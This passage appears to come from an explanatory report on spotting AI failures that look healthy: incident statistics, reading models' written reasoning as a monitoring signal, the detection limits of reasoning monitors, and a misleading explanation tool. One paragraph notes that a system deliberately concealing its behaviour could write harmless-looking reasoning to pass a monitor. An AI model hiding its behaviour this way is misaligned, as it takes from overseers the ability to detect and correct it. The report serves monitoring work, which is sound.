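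Bajaj's own count is closer to a measurement. Of 36 AI incidents in public sources such as court documents, 19 (53%) raised no alert, and people discovered them through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. Serious harm is more likely to appear in these sources, and the collection includes the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which dates from 1999 and does not use a language model. Pandey independently labeled the type of failure in 20 of the incidents and agreed with Bajaj on all of them, but only Bajaj judged which incidents had raised no alert. Bajaj's references also need checking, since one gives the catalog number of Wu's June study with a different title and authors.

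### Reasoning text as a signal

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Operators with access to this text can use it as another log. For example, if a shop's assistant relies on an old returns policy, its answer may look normal while its reasoning includes the policy's date.

An agent's recorded reasoning helps explain a failure only if it mentions whatever changed the answer. Operators can test this by running the same task with and without a particular input, such as an old policy. If the answer changes, the input influenced it, and they can check whether the reasoning mentioned it. Each version needs several runs because a model's answers to the same question may vary by chance.

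The limit on detecting failures that look healthy also applies to monitors that read an agent's reasoning. If the reasoning mentions the cause in 40% of affected answers and looks normal in the rest, a monitor that reads only the reasoning can detect at most 40.6% of these failures at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

A mention is therefore much stronger evidence than its absence. Suppose 1% of the assistant's answers depend on the old policy, and the reasoning mentions it in 40% of those cases and in no others. A mention then proves that the answer depends on the old policy, but the absence of a mention lowers the chance only from 1% to 0.6%.

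Pandey simulated a similar problem with separate software that explains a model's decisions. The model scored transactions for risk, mainly by how quickly a customer was making them, but the software gave the customer's location as the main reason. Removing the location changed the score by less than 4%, while removing the speed of transactions changed it by 45%. The wrong explanation didn't make the score less accurate, so a monitor that checked only the decisions would have found nothing wrong, and an investigator who trusted the explanation would have looked at the wrong input.

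A model's words sometimes reveal a failure's cause. In Wu's case of the alert that got into a chat history, the model began its irrelevant answer by mentioning a follow-up to a system alert. The false analysis of a platform crisis gave the user no such clue, and the evidence was in the prompt. A system that deliberately concealed its behavior could also write harmless-looking reasoning, so operators cannot treat such text as proof that nothing is wrong.

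Operators who store prompts and tool results can check the model's reasoning by seeing which inputs it had and repeating the run without one of them. But they have to know which input to suspect, because removing each one in turn from a long task could require hundreds of runs.
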